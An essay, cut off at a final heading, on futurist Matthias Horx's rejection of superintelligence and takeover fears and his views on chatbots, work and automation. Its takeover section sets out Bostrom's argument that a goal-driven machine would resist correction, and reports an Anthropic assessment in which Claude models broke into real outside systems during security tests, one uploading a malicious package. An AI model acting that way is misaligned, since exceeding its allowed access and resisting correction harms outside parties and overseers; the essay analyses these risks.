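# Matthias Horx on artificial intelligence: the case against superintelligence fears and AI hype

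## Who Matthias Horx is and how Horx came to doubt digital technology

Matthias Horx (born 1955) is a German futurist, author and public speaker who lives in Vienna and is one of the best-known forecasters in the German-speaking world. Since the early 1990s he has made his living describing social and economic change to companies, politicians and general readers. He regards the fear of superintelligent machines, which would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, as a modern myth. He also thinks the commercial excitement about artificial intelligence is overblown, and wants people to judge technology by what it does for human life. He argues as an observer of society, trained in sociology and journalism, and has published no work in computer science.

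### From magazine journalism to forecasting

In *Alles wird sich neu formen*, an interview with Pfister for the magazine Schweizer Illustrierte, Horx described himself as a technology-loving child of the 1960s, preoccupied with the moon landing. After studying sociology in Frankfurt from 1973 to 1980, he drew comics and wrote science fiction. Horx Future GmbH's *Curriculum Vitae Matthias Horx* also lists work from 1980 to 1991 as an author and editor at the monthly Tempo, the weekly Die Zeit and the travel magazine Merian. In those years he wrote about the spirit of the age and, increasingly, consumption. In *Alles wird gut*, a critical profile in the weekly Jungle World, Müller (2003) remarked that consumption was a bugbear of Critical Theory, the school of social thought based in Frankfurt.

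In 1993 Horx and Peter Wippermann founded the Trendbüro, a marketing consultancy in Hamburg. Its clients included Philip Morris, Unilever and Beiersdorf, according to London Speaker Bureau's *Matthias Horx*. Two bestselling "Trend Books" date from the same period. Horx has since criticised this kind of work. In baff's *Die seltsame Zukunft* (2022), he wrote that futurism in the 1990s turned from flying cars and nuclear wars to marketing and consumer behaviour. He argued that people who talk about trends are really talking about the present, and that a trend guru can never be wrong because he only explains or favours whatever is new.

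The Zukunftsinstitut ("future institute") followed in 1998, according to Horx's CV, the institute's team page and *Next Generation of Business*, a slide deck by its later head, Gatterer. London Speaker Bureau dates the founding to 1996. The institute grew into a consultancy with offices in Frankfurt and Vienna and, by Horx's count, 40 employees. It developed "visions" for companies, built early-warning systems and analysed megatrends, the industry's term for shifts that last decades, such as globalisation or individualisation.

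It is unclear when Horx left the Zukunftsinstitut, because his published biographies give no date. An undated legal notice from the institute lists him as its owner, and TÜV NORD (2017), a German technical inspection company that interviewed him for its magazine, still described him as founder and co-owner in June 2017. By 2024 the managing director was Harry Gatterer, according to Zukunftsinstitut's *Harry Gatterer* (2024), but this is weak evidence that Horx had left, since Gatterer already shared the post when Horx owned the firm. The best evidence of a break is that in 2023 Horx and other researchers founded The Future:Project, a think tank in Frankfurt for what they call holistic forecasting, which combines systems theory, psychology, economics and other fields. Premium Speakers' *Matthias Horx* describes him as its co-founder and mentor.

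Horx's views changed with the new venture. In an interview with the trade paper Österreichische Textilzeitung, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist ein Irrtum* ("Artificial intelligence is an error"; Hollogschwandtner, 2024), he said that the megatrends that had seemed to describe the future reliably for 30 years no longer helped. He also called himself a convinced humanist.

### The books, and where Horx speaks about AI

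Redner & Perspektiven, an agency that books Horx as a speaker, lists 19 of his titles from 1997 to 2025 on its page *Matthias Horx*. The table below shows those most relevant to technology and the future. Where the agency gives a later edition's date, the table gives the year of first publication.

| Year | Book | Thesis in a line |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | *Wie wir leben werden* (How We Will Live) | Two children born in 2000 on different continents grow up into a global knowledge society that replaces the industrial one. |
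| 2007 | *Anleitung zum Zukunftsoptimismus* (Guidance on Future Optimism) | The world is not getting worse. |
| 2007 | *Technolution* | Technology evolves, so forecasters should study it with the tools of evolutionary theory. |
| 2011 | *Das Megatrend-Prinzip* (The Megatrend Principle) | Megatrends explain how tomorrow's world comes about. |
| 2013 | *Zukunft wagen* (Daring the Future) | People can learn to deal wisely with what nobody can foresee. |
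| 2019 | *15½ Regeln für die Zukunft* (15½ Rules for the Future) | Every trend produces a countertrend, and the future is a decision. |
| 2024 | *Das KI-Manifest* (The AI Manifesto) | The contrast with machines brings out what makes people human. |
| 2024 | *15 Gegentrends* (15 Countertrends) | Countertrends turn the future in a new direction. |

By 2019, Horx was giving AI its own chapter. In the fourth rule of *15½ Regeln für die Zukunft*, he tells readers to trust natural intelligence instead of fearing the artificial kind, and in the first he warns them against "future bullshit". He then devoted a whole book to the subject, *Das KI-Manifest*, which contains 37 "slogans, theses and commandments" on AI and human creativity. The civil-liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst recommended the book as a deeply human critique in *AI manifesto* (2026). It highlighted Horx's discussion of the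 claim that AI gets dumber the more it develops, and his criticism of AI art and of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. The group was already sympathetic to Horx's position, having reached much the same conclusions in its own series on AI.

Between books, Horx comments on AI in a free "future column" on his website, a family podcast, talks, and many interviews with newspapers and trade papers. One column, Horx Future GmbH's *Das Neue ist nicht immer das Bessere* ("The new is not always the better"), comes close to setting a standard for technology. It says that real novelty appears when an invention meets realistic intentions for human well-being, and when the social and the technical come together. Horx, Horx and Horx-Strathern's *Zukunftsfragen* presents the podcast as a monthly conversation between generations. DIGITAL X's *Matthias Horx* announced one of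 his talks, a session on AI "at the turning point", for a business event on digital technology.

Horx is a commercial trend researcher, and his opinion matters in the debate about AI partly because he reaches people who decide what a firm buys or a school teaches. In August 2023, the German federal government discussed AI in its podcast episode *Folge 62 Aus Regierungskreisen* with two guests, the research minister Bettina Stark-Watzinger and Horx. On the podcast, Horx said that futurists like himself run think tanks for companies and for politics, and he spoke of what he hears from the ministries. Europaforum's *Matthias Horx* (2019) also credited him with influence in boardrooms and in politics. He speaks to decision-makers in their own language and has no AI model or chip to sell, but he does sell speeches and seminars, and a distinctive opinion helps him sell them.

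The highest praise for Horx should be treated with caution. Bundesbank's *Kurzbiografie Matthias Horx*, on the website of Germany's central bank, calls him the most influential trend researcher in the German-speaking world. But that phrase and the description of him as a technology-loving boy in the 1960s also appear in Horx Future GmbH's *Biography*, so this is self-description that hosts have passed on. More independent writers have both admired and mocked him. Kopplin (2009), in *The Guru of the Future*, a piece for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, called him a modern-day prophet, and Müller had already compared him to Nostradamus. None of this makes him an authority on what machines can or cannot do. The case for listening to him rests on his judgement of how societies adopt new technology and on his forecasting record, which includes some well-known misses.

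### The admission of 2023

Horx says he was not always a sceptic. On the government podcast, the host, Joel Kaczmarek, asked him how Germany could better manage the move to a digital society. Horx answered that the whole field had been naive, and that for many years he had been "a very one-dimensional advocate of digital strategies". He said he and others had often failed to examine the effects of those strategies, above all on how people communicate.

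The details he gave are mostly about the internet. He described its cultural harms as hatred, intrusive ways of addressing other people, and a constantly rising threshold of excitement. He also had two economic complaints. Digitalisation was supposed to create a highly productive society and had not really done so. He had also seen companies in a crisis of purpose buy a great deal of computer equipment in the hope of solving problems that lay in their culture or ideas. He based this last observation on his own consulting work and gave no figures for it.

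The earlier record only partly supports the confession. Some titles from the years of the first internet boom sound enthusiastic, such as *Smart Capitalism* (2001), whose subtitle announces the end of exploitation. But a title is weak evidence, and by 2010 Horx was writing about technology quite soberly. At the start of Zukunftsinstitut's *Das Technolution-Modell* (2010), a paper on the ideas of the 2007 book, Horx conceded that futurists have a poor record of forecasting technology. They had often named the right invention but got the date and the path of development wrong. A talk on the same model, Horx Future GmbH's *The co-evolution between technology and humankind*, also starts from failure, with the questions of why people do not live on the moon and why so many sensational promises have ended as flops or niche products.

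Also in 2010, Horx predicted that within five or six years nobody would be talking about Facebook. When reminded of this in the Augsburger Allgemeine's *Wir schießen gerne mit den alten Kanonen auf neue Phänomene* (2024), he laughed and said that he had been too quick, and angry. Whatever its worth, the forecast shows that he was not uncritical of everything digital at the time.

By June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release, Horx already held most of his present opinions on AI. He told TÜV NORD that much of the talk about AI was "pure hype", and that people were peddling horror stories that in time become as irrefutable as religious myths. He expected the internet to change daily life less in the coming years than it had before, and foresaw a period of "digital review" in which people would sort the useful from the useless. Yet he was fond of his Macs and his Tesla, and thought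 the car proved that computers can learn to drive. Driving was on his short list of jobs that people could hand over to machines.

Horx did change his view on this last point. By the 2023 podcast, after years of driving electric cars with a good deal of automation, he was more pessimistic. He said that for cars to drive themselves safely at higher speeds on a motorway, Germany would have to rebuild the whole motorway so that machines could read it. A few misplaced lane markings at roadworks could cause an accident, he argued, and accidents would end the technology. He still hoped for automated freight, and called a working version of it a real utopia.

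Horx's "one-dimensional" years were probably the 1990s and early 2000s, and he seems to have changed his mind in stages, first about predictions and gadgets, then about social media, and last about automation. The word "one-dimensional" may make the change look sharper than it was, since a story of conversion suits a public speaker. But the reason he gives for the change has stayed the same. In December 2024 he told the Augsburger Allgemeine that humanity was living through its third media crisis, after those set off by writing and the printing press. He said that printing had dreadful side effects at first and fed religious fanaticism, and that the internet and AI were now changing how people communicate "in a dangerous way". Horx does therefore think AI is dangerous, but he means the danger to conversation and attention, which he expects societies to learn to contain.

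### Four terms in the AI debate

The dangers that Horx dismisses are of another kind, and the public debate often runs them together.

A *superintelligence* is a machine that surpasses human intelligence in almost every field, according to the publisher's summary of *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The worry, according to the same summary, is that such a machine would be hard to control and that humanity's future might come to depend on it, as the future of gorillas now depends on people.

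The *singularity* is the supposed point at which change becomes too fast for people to follow or control. This could happen if an AI system became good enough at AI research to design a better system, which then designed a better one still, with each round quicker than the last. Some writers use the word much more loosely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that we are in the singularity now. His statement provoked Andreas Dengel, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, to warn against the hype in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, so some of the impatience with this vocabulary comes from inside the field.

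In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs. This could happen without a singularity, if people slowly handed over one decision after another. Superintelligence does not by definition lead to a takeover, since people might build such a machine and keep it in check. Most of the argument is about whether they could. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Horx and the minister recorded their conversation five months later.

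*Generative AI*, unlike the other three, was already an everyday product by then. It is software, such as ChatGPT, that learns patterns from very large collections of text, pictures or code and uses them to produce similar material. In the podcast, Horx distinguished it from what he calls analytical AI, which sifts data in the background. He gave the examples of searching for new molecules and coordinating electricity from two or three million small producers with rooftop solar panels. He had many objections to generative AI but few to analytical AI.

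Horx also said in the podcast that "artificial intelligence" is itself partly a mythological term. In 2017 he applied the idea of myth to horror stories about machines, and in 2023 to the computer that does the homework, plays with the children and takes out the rubbish. He recalled that when adults describe such a machine, some clever girls ask whether they will still be allowed to paint and talk themselves.

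## Why Horx rejects superintelligence and AI takeover

Horx put his case against the horror stories most compactly in June 2017, when TÜV NORD asked him for a forecast on artificial intelligence. His answer runs to about a hundred words, which is too short for a finished argument, but the parts of one are there. In logical order they look like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to operate logically.
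2. Consciousness is something else, and the debate about AI confuses the two.
3. People need feelings, instinct, intuition and soul, which exist only in carbon-based bodies.
4. So much of what is existentially crucial for people lies beyond the reach of a machine.

Horx first concluded that the horror stories work like religious myths and then gave these reasons, which he seems to have thought supported that conclusion.

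### Intelligence, consciousness and carbon

The distinction between intelligence and consciousness is sound, since a program can play brilliant chess without experiencing anything. It also refutes the common fear that a computer will one day become conscious and start to hate its makers.

However, Horx's definition of intelligence was already dated in 2017. He spoke of handing jobs such as spotting standard tumours to "expert systems", which are programs that follow rules supplied by human specialists. The leading tumour-recognition software then learned from large collections of labelled images instead. Much of what AI does well is closer to trained perception than to logic.

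The claim about carbon is harder to settle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program cannot by itself produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anything wet. The philosopher David Chalmers took the opposite view in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagined a surgeon replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave as before, and it is hard to say at which chip the experience would fade. Nobody has a test that decides between the two views. The disagreement hardly matters for the question of takeover, because Searle's imaginary machine answers questions as well as a native speaker does, and he denies only that it understands them. So a philosopher who sides with Horx about minds accepts that a machine without one could behave like a clever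 person.

In 2017 Horx had placed feeling outside intelligence, but in the Bundesregierung podcast of August 2023 he said that human intelligence itself is spontaneous and creative, with seemingly irrational elements that have to do with feelings, the body and instincts. The later version is stronger, since a machine without a body would then lack some of the intelligence as well as the inner life. He also said that computers can never replace people in many activities, and must never do so. The prohibition would be unnecessary if the impossibility were certain.

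The 2017 argument does support a conclusion about value. Horx told TÜV NORD that he did not want a robot chef because he enjoys cooking as a slow, social, even meditative activity, and no advance in robotics could refute that. But the fear of AI takeover is about power, and something can be dangerous without having feelings or intuition. Viruses, for example, have killed millions of people.

### Why futurists keep telling the same story

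Horx's other argument is about the people who tell the stories. In his 2017 Monocle essay *The Strange Future*, he asked why talks about the future are so alike, with chips under the skin, robots everywhere, self-driving cars, and an artificial intelligence that will come "over" us. His answer was that futurists work in an entertainment business. They become famous if people remember what they said, whether or not it was right, and people remember what is loud and thrilling. Horx wrote that George Orwell and Aldous Huxley never saw themselves as futurists but are still celebrities because "fear needs a narrative".

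This is a plausible account of why the takeover story spreads. In September 2026, the German news site ntv ran an article on how a super-AI might wipe out humanity under a line about humanity's fate as a paperclip. But the occasion was more serious than that line suggests. According to Stoppel (2026), in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*, an employee's departure from the AI company Anthropic had stirred up the debate, and some insiders thought extinction within a few years was a real risk. The story may be popular because it is thrilling, but that does little to settle whether it is true.

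Many German critics also say that talk of superintelligence is advertising for the companies that want to build it. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, replied that this confuses a promise with a warning. Companies use the word as a promise, as Mark Zuckerberg did in July 2025 when he announced "personal superintelligence" for everyone. But Fersen argued that they fight the warnings, and that people who dismiss the subject as marketing adopt the position of those who want to speed AI up. This seems right about the warnings, but it doesn't refute Horx's complaint about the promises.

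### The runaway narrative

Horx wrote in the essay that long-term technology forecasts can never be falsified, because when the technology fails to appear, the forecasters say it will come later. He called this the "runaway" narrative. His examples were mostly machines that people had expected for decades, such as flying cars and household robots.

AI also has a history of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could not, and others kept making similar predictions with later dates.

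Still, the charge proves less than Horx wanted. The passing of time can't refute a claim that superintelligence will arrive one day, with no date given, but that doesn't make the claim false. Critics have to argue about the mechanism instead of the timing. Forecasts with dates can fail, and Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor Horx uses as his example of a celebrity futurist, doesn't fit the charge well because he has made such forecasts. He has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, since *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He may turn out to be wrong, but he has not moved the dates back. Horx did something close to that himself when he told the Augsburger Allgemeine in December 2024 that his failed forecast about Facebook had come true, only "much later".

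In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everybody had expected too little progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. By Todd's scoring, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, which fits Horx's suspicion of people with something to sell. AI experts expected progress to be slower than it was, and the public and the "superforecasters" were furthest off.

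Horx recommended that last group, the superforecasters, whom the American psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by their unusually good record on many kinds of question. In *The Strange Future*, Horx praised them as careful, self-critical and wary of linear models. On AI, their caution led them to forecast poorly. Todd's exercise covered only 18 months, and its questions concerned things like test scores and revenue, which have no bearing on whether machines will seize control. But it is evidence against the idea that AI milestones always arrive later than predicted.

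### Transhumanism, and the latest word on takeover

Horx gave the singularity one line in *The Strange Future*, where he wrote that Kurzweil is famous because it is a "fascinating mad (and sad)" idea, not because it is on its way. The idea is part of transhumanism, which hopes to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Krüger (2021) traced the singularity through authors such as Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and noted that it had become increasingly important to such visions over the previous 20 years.

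Horx once sounded much closer to these writers. In the mocking 2003 profile, Müller described a book in which Horx expected "extropian" technology to cancel the law that all matter decays, followed by transhumanism, a symbiosis of human and machine. Within a thousand years, people would travel by shifting the constants of space and time and fight wars with black holes. Müller was a hostile reader and may have missed a joke. But if his account is fair, Horx had also written long-range technology forecasts that nobody alive could check, and his later impatience with the genre was partly directed at his own earlier work.

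Horx's latest article or interview to mention an AI takeover appears to be the shortened German version of *The Strange Future*, published in baff in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It keeps the item about AI taking over but drops the line on Kurzweil. Horx has said a good deal about AI since then, but he seems to have made no public statement on superintelligence in 2025 or 2026. In January 2025 Pfister asked him whether AI would replace people, and he answered that people remain indispensable in emotional and complex matters. An undated list of lectures on his website, *The Future Thinker*, includes a talk on the world up to 2050 in which the digital cycle "passes its peak and loses the hype", and anyone who expects such a peak has little reason to worry about far more advanced AI.

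### Bostrom's argument about goals

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known case for worrying about superintelligence, avoids the confusion that Horx complained of. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would experience anything.

Bostrom argues that a system can be very good at reaching goals whatever the goals are, so greater intelligence does not by itself bring kinder or wiser aims. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged, and acquiring money, materials and computing power are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. It is also very hard to write down a goal that covers everything people care about. So a machine that plans far better than people but has a slightly wrong goal would have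 a reason to resist correction, and quite possibly the means. In Bostrom's famous example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

None of this requires hatred or ambition. A chess program protects its king without fearing death, because losing the king means losing the game.

There are reasonable grounds for doubting Bostrom's argument, but Horx has used none of them. Under the orthogonality thesis, great skill and alien goals can go together, but the thesis leaves open how likely this is. Systems that learn from human writing may pick up human aims along with human abilities. Bostrom also assumes a machine that pursues one goal consistently over a long time, which AI systems may never do. Horx has said instead that machines lack consciousness, feeling and soul, and Bostrom could agree. To conclude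 from this that machines will not take over, Horx needs the further premise that a machine cannot gain control over people without something that only a living body supplies.

### Goals without drives

That something could be a drive. Animals want to survive and dominate because evolution shaped them that way, and a machine has no such past. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). It would fit Horx's position well, since he counts instinct among the things that need a body.

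Horx's argument works well against the danger as films portray it. It is weaker against Bostrom, who argues that a machine needs no drive of its own to be dangerous because the task people give it is enough.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions presented the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to the developers' intentions, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

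Calling this a small takeover would be an exaggeration. A misconfiguration made the incidents possible, the models were carrying out security tests, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models' behavior can be explained without a wish for power, but this is a problem for the premise about drives, because software with no body or survival instinct broke into real systems while pursuing a goal that somebody had set for it. Four incidents cannot show whether such recklessness would grow into the systematic pursuit of resources that Bostrom describes.

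### Knowledge without a body

Knowledge is the more promising candidate, since acting effectively in the world may take a feel for situations that only creatures with bodies acquire. Horx's 2023 remark that human intelligence includes feeling and instinct suggests this idea. In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business made a similar but more precise case. She said that AI always drives with its eyes on the rear-view mirror, while people can sense what might become relevant next, often from priorities they cannot easily put into words.

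In *The AI Cargo Cult*, published two months before Horx's interview with TÜV NORD, the American writer Kevin Kelly (2017) also treated the belief in a superhuman AI as a myth, but gave reasons that apply to Bostrom. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no single meaning. He also argued that thinking alone cannot produce most new knowledge, because somebody has to run experiments, which take time. There is no sign that Horx drew on this essay, though it would have helped him.

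If intuition needs a body, there should be hard intellectual work that machines cannot do. Mathematics was a fair place to look for it, since checking a proof is a matter of logic, but finding one takes a sense of which approach is worth years of effort. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

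A defender of Horx could answer that a proof is pure logical operation, which he always allowed machines. A human was also involved. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But then Horx's category of logical operation has become enormous. Either the most famous problem in mathematics was solved with little intuition at the end, or a machine without a body had something that serves the same purpose. Either way, the lack of a body is no longer a reason to expect machines to fail at hard thinking.

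It may still be a reason to expect them to fail at running the world, which, unlike a proof, involves factories, power stations and frightened people. A machine that wanted to get rid of humanity would first have to replace the workers who keep its electricity on. This seems the best version of Horx's position, and it has some support within the field. In the warning against talk of the singularity, Dengel argued that more powerful models are not enough, and that AI also needs physical knowledge and models of the world. But Dengel presented these as things for engineers to add, whereas Horx considers the gap permanent. Bostrom also has a reply, which is that a capable system could behave well until it no longer depends on people. A takeover also doesn't have to be violent, since people might gradually give up control for convenience, which is close to Horx's own worry that people adapt themselves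 to machines.

How much protection the remaining gaps give is partly an empirical question, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has examined. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

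The first half of that judgement gives Horx some support, since METR, a well-informed outside reviewer, did not think the models of mid-2026 were likely to cause catastrophe. But METR based this view on how much those models could do, which most of the forecasters in Todd's exercise had underestimated.

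## Horx on ChatGPT, AI at work and a human-centred use of technology

Horx has said far more about the AI that people already use than about superintelligence, and readers can check much of it. He gave his fullest account on the German government's podcast in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. The research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, talked mostly about training enough specialists and keeping Germany competitive, while Horx talked about what people want the machines for. He called artificial intelligence a "mythological" term and saw behind it an old hope of complete comfort.

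### The quiet machine and the parrot

The host asked where AI would bring the most change, and Horx named the laboratory. Cancer researchers need analytical tools to work through gigantic amounts of data, he said, and the effect of such tools is very wide, although the public hardly notices it. He said the media instead argue about the "stochastic parrot" that now appears in people's browsers and could write individual love letters to two thousand people in three seconds.

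The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means involving chance. A language model learns from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which, and writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece. Bender and her colleagues argued that such a system strings language together without reference to meaning, which readers supply themselves. This is still a fair description of how a chatbot's training begins, but it is no longer a good guide to what such systems can't do, given their work in mathematics in 2026.

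Horx welcomes AI in the laboratory and distrusts chatbots, but the two are not clearly separate technically. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2024 for predicting how molecules fit together, uses a diffusion method related to the one in image generators. So a generative technique can do the quiet work that Horx likes. His distinction makes more sense as one between using AI to work on a problem in the background and using it to take a person's place in a conversation. He came close to saying this in January 2025, when he told Pfister that AI makes life easier where it works in silence.

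On the podcast, Horx said that nobody yet knew how well conversational AI would work in practice, and that he would not like to be the minister who had to decide. He worried that pupils would use it for all their homework, but added that technologies already on the market do not disappear quickly, which he considered a good thing. He also thought the public had too narrow an idea of digital schooling. He said that giving every pupil a laptop was only a beginning, and that digitised lessons followed by automatic tests would neglect creativity and inner stability. Stark-Watzinger agreed, citing the education researcher John Hattie's finding that the teacher matters most.

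### Creative jobs

Horx's most concrete warning in 2023 was about creative occupations. They had grown strongly for years, especially in big cities, and he thought demand for their work could now fall. He counted himself among those who would have trouble. He was unsentimental about some of the losses because he saw no need for a colleague to write the same sports report for the hundredth time.

Horx refused to say whether AI was a threat or an opportunity, and called the either-or question "digital thinking". He compared AI to the industrial robots of 50 years earlier. Workers feared for their jobs then, but people are now glad that factory workers no longer have ruined backs by the age of 50. Stark-Watzinger said the situation was different because automation was reaching more complex work for the first time. She hoped it would free scarce specialists for more demanding tasks.

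The warning was a good one, since the reversal Horx thought possible had already begun when he spoke. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job advertisements on a large freelancing platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for work the software could easily take over, such as writing and coding, fell by 21% relative to more manual jobs. After image generators appeared, those for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17%. Freelancers are easier to drop than employees, so the figures don't apply to all creative work.

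He also expected personal presence and real emotion to become more precious as machines produced the rest. He had made the same point before ChatGPT. In a post for Müller Martini, a Swiss maker of bookbinding machines, Wassermann (2019) reported Horx's view that the unique and tangible become a luxury once everything is endlessly copied. The prediction is plausible for concerts and keynote speakers, but it is hard to test because Horx has not said whose income should rise or by how much.

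### Whether correcting AI costs more than it saves

Horx made his boldest checkable claim in the January 2025 interview. He said that people tell companies they can cut staff and become much more productive with AI, and that this is often a fallacy. According to Horx, improving and evaluating the AI's output usually takes more effort than letting experienced teams do the job.

Six months later, a good experiment supported him. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025), the testing organisation METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. Part of the lost time went on reading and cleaning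 up the AI's code, which is exactly the extra work Horx had in mind.

METR did not find the same slowdown when it ran a second round with newer tools, which it described in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers now declined to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. These programmers may be wrong about how much AI helps, as the first group was, but their refusal to work without it makes the earlier slowdown hard to generalise.

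The programmers also worked alone rather than in teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, comes closer to Horx's comparison. It reports an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who worked on a product problem alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it, and in less time. A defender of Horx could fairly object that the experimenters had formed the pairs for the study, whereas Horx spoke of practised teams.

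The best recent figures for scientists come from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), which surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. This is a self-estimate, and METR's programmers got theirs badly wrong. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, also helped to run the study. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

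Horx was right that checking takes the most work, but wrong, at least by 2026, that it usually cancels out the gain. His older doubt about whether digital technology makes whole societies more productive has held up better. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or working hours. The average time saving was about 3%. The data end in 2024, though, and it would not be unusual for a useful technology to take several years to visibly affect the economy.

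### Dataists and care robots

In 2023 Horx used the word "dataists", or data fetishists, for people who believe that robots can replace nursing care. He did not object to machines for auxiliary tasks. *What do I stand for and what is my work*, a statement on his website, lists robots caring for the elderly as "future bullshit", along with refrigerators that talk to coffee machines.

Japan's government has spent heavily on care robots. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home, where staff tried a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid that led exercises. He found that the devices tended to make extra work because somebody had to fetch, supervise and clean them. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's study of Japanese nursing homes, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), was more favourable. Homes with robots had less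 trouble keeping staff, and they employed more care workers on flexible contracts rather than replacing them with machines.

Both studies fit Horx's view of what robots can do in care. But they predate the latest AI, and better software could make the robots less clumsy. Horx's case against the dataists is weaker because he named none of them. On the podcast, Stark-Watzinger came closest to their view when she said a talking humanoid robot could do quite a lot, but she was not proposing to abolish nurses.

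### The matrix effect on the motorway

Horx uses the term "matrix effect" for people turning themselves into machines or rebuilding their surroundings for machines. People end up adapting to technology that was meant to adapt to them. The car is a good historical example, since twentieth-century cities gave it much of their street space. Horx's example from the home is the smart house, which he said in Wassermann's post turns residents into their own electronic caretakers.

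Horx goes further when he predicts that driverless cars would need a rebuilt motorway. In November 2025 the American company Waymo began taking passengers onto ordinary freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Its engineers had adapted the cars to the roads, using laser sensors, cameras, radar and detailed maps made in advance. By early 2026 Waymo was also carrying passengers in Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and Baidu's Apollo Go ran driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

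Germany has moved more slowly, but it also supplies a counterexample. In December 2024 the authorities approved a Mercedes system that drives itself at up to 95 km/h on existing motorways, so the engineering did not require new ones. The driver may look away but has to take over when asked. The system works only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle, and it still cannot handle roadworks, as Horx would have expected. In January 2026 Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class because few customers wanted to pay for it.

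Horx also predicted that accidents would kill the technology at once. Two months after the podcast, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. The accident finished Cruise but not driverless cars, which Waymo continued to run in the same city.

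Horx longed for automated freight. Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, though within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the truck maker's request. This is some way short of Horx's utopia, but much closer than he seems to have thought possible without rebuilding the road.

A milder version of the matrix effect still holds. Operators choose cities that suit their cars, map those cities in detail, and keep people on call to help when a car can't handle a situation. But if any accommodation to a machine counts as the matrix effect, every technology since the plough has had it, and the idea no longer distinguishes AI from other technologies.

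### Human Digital

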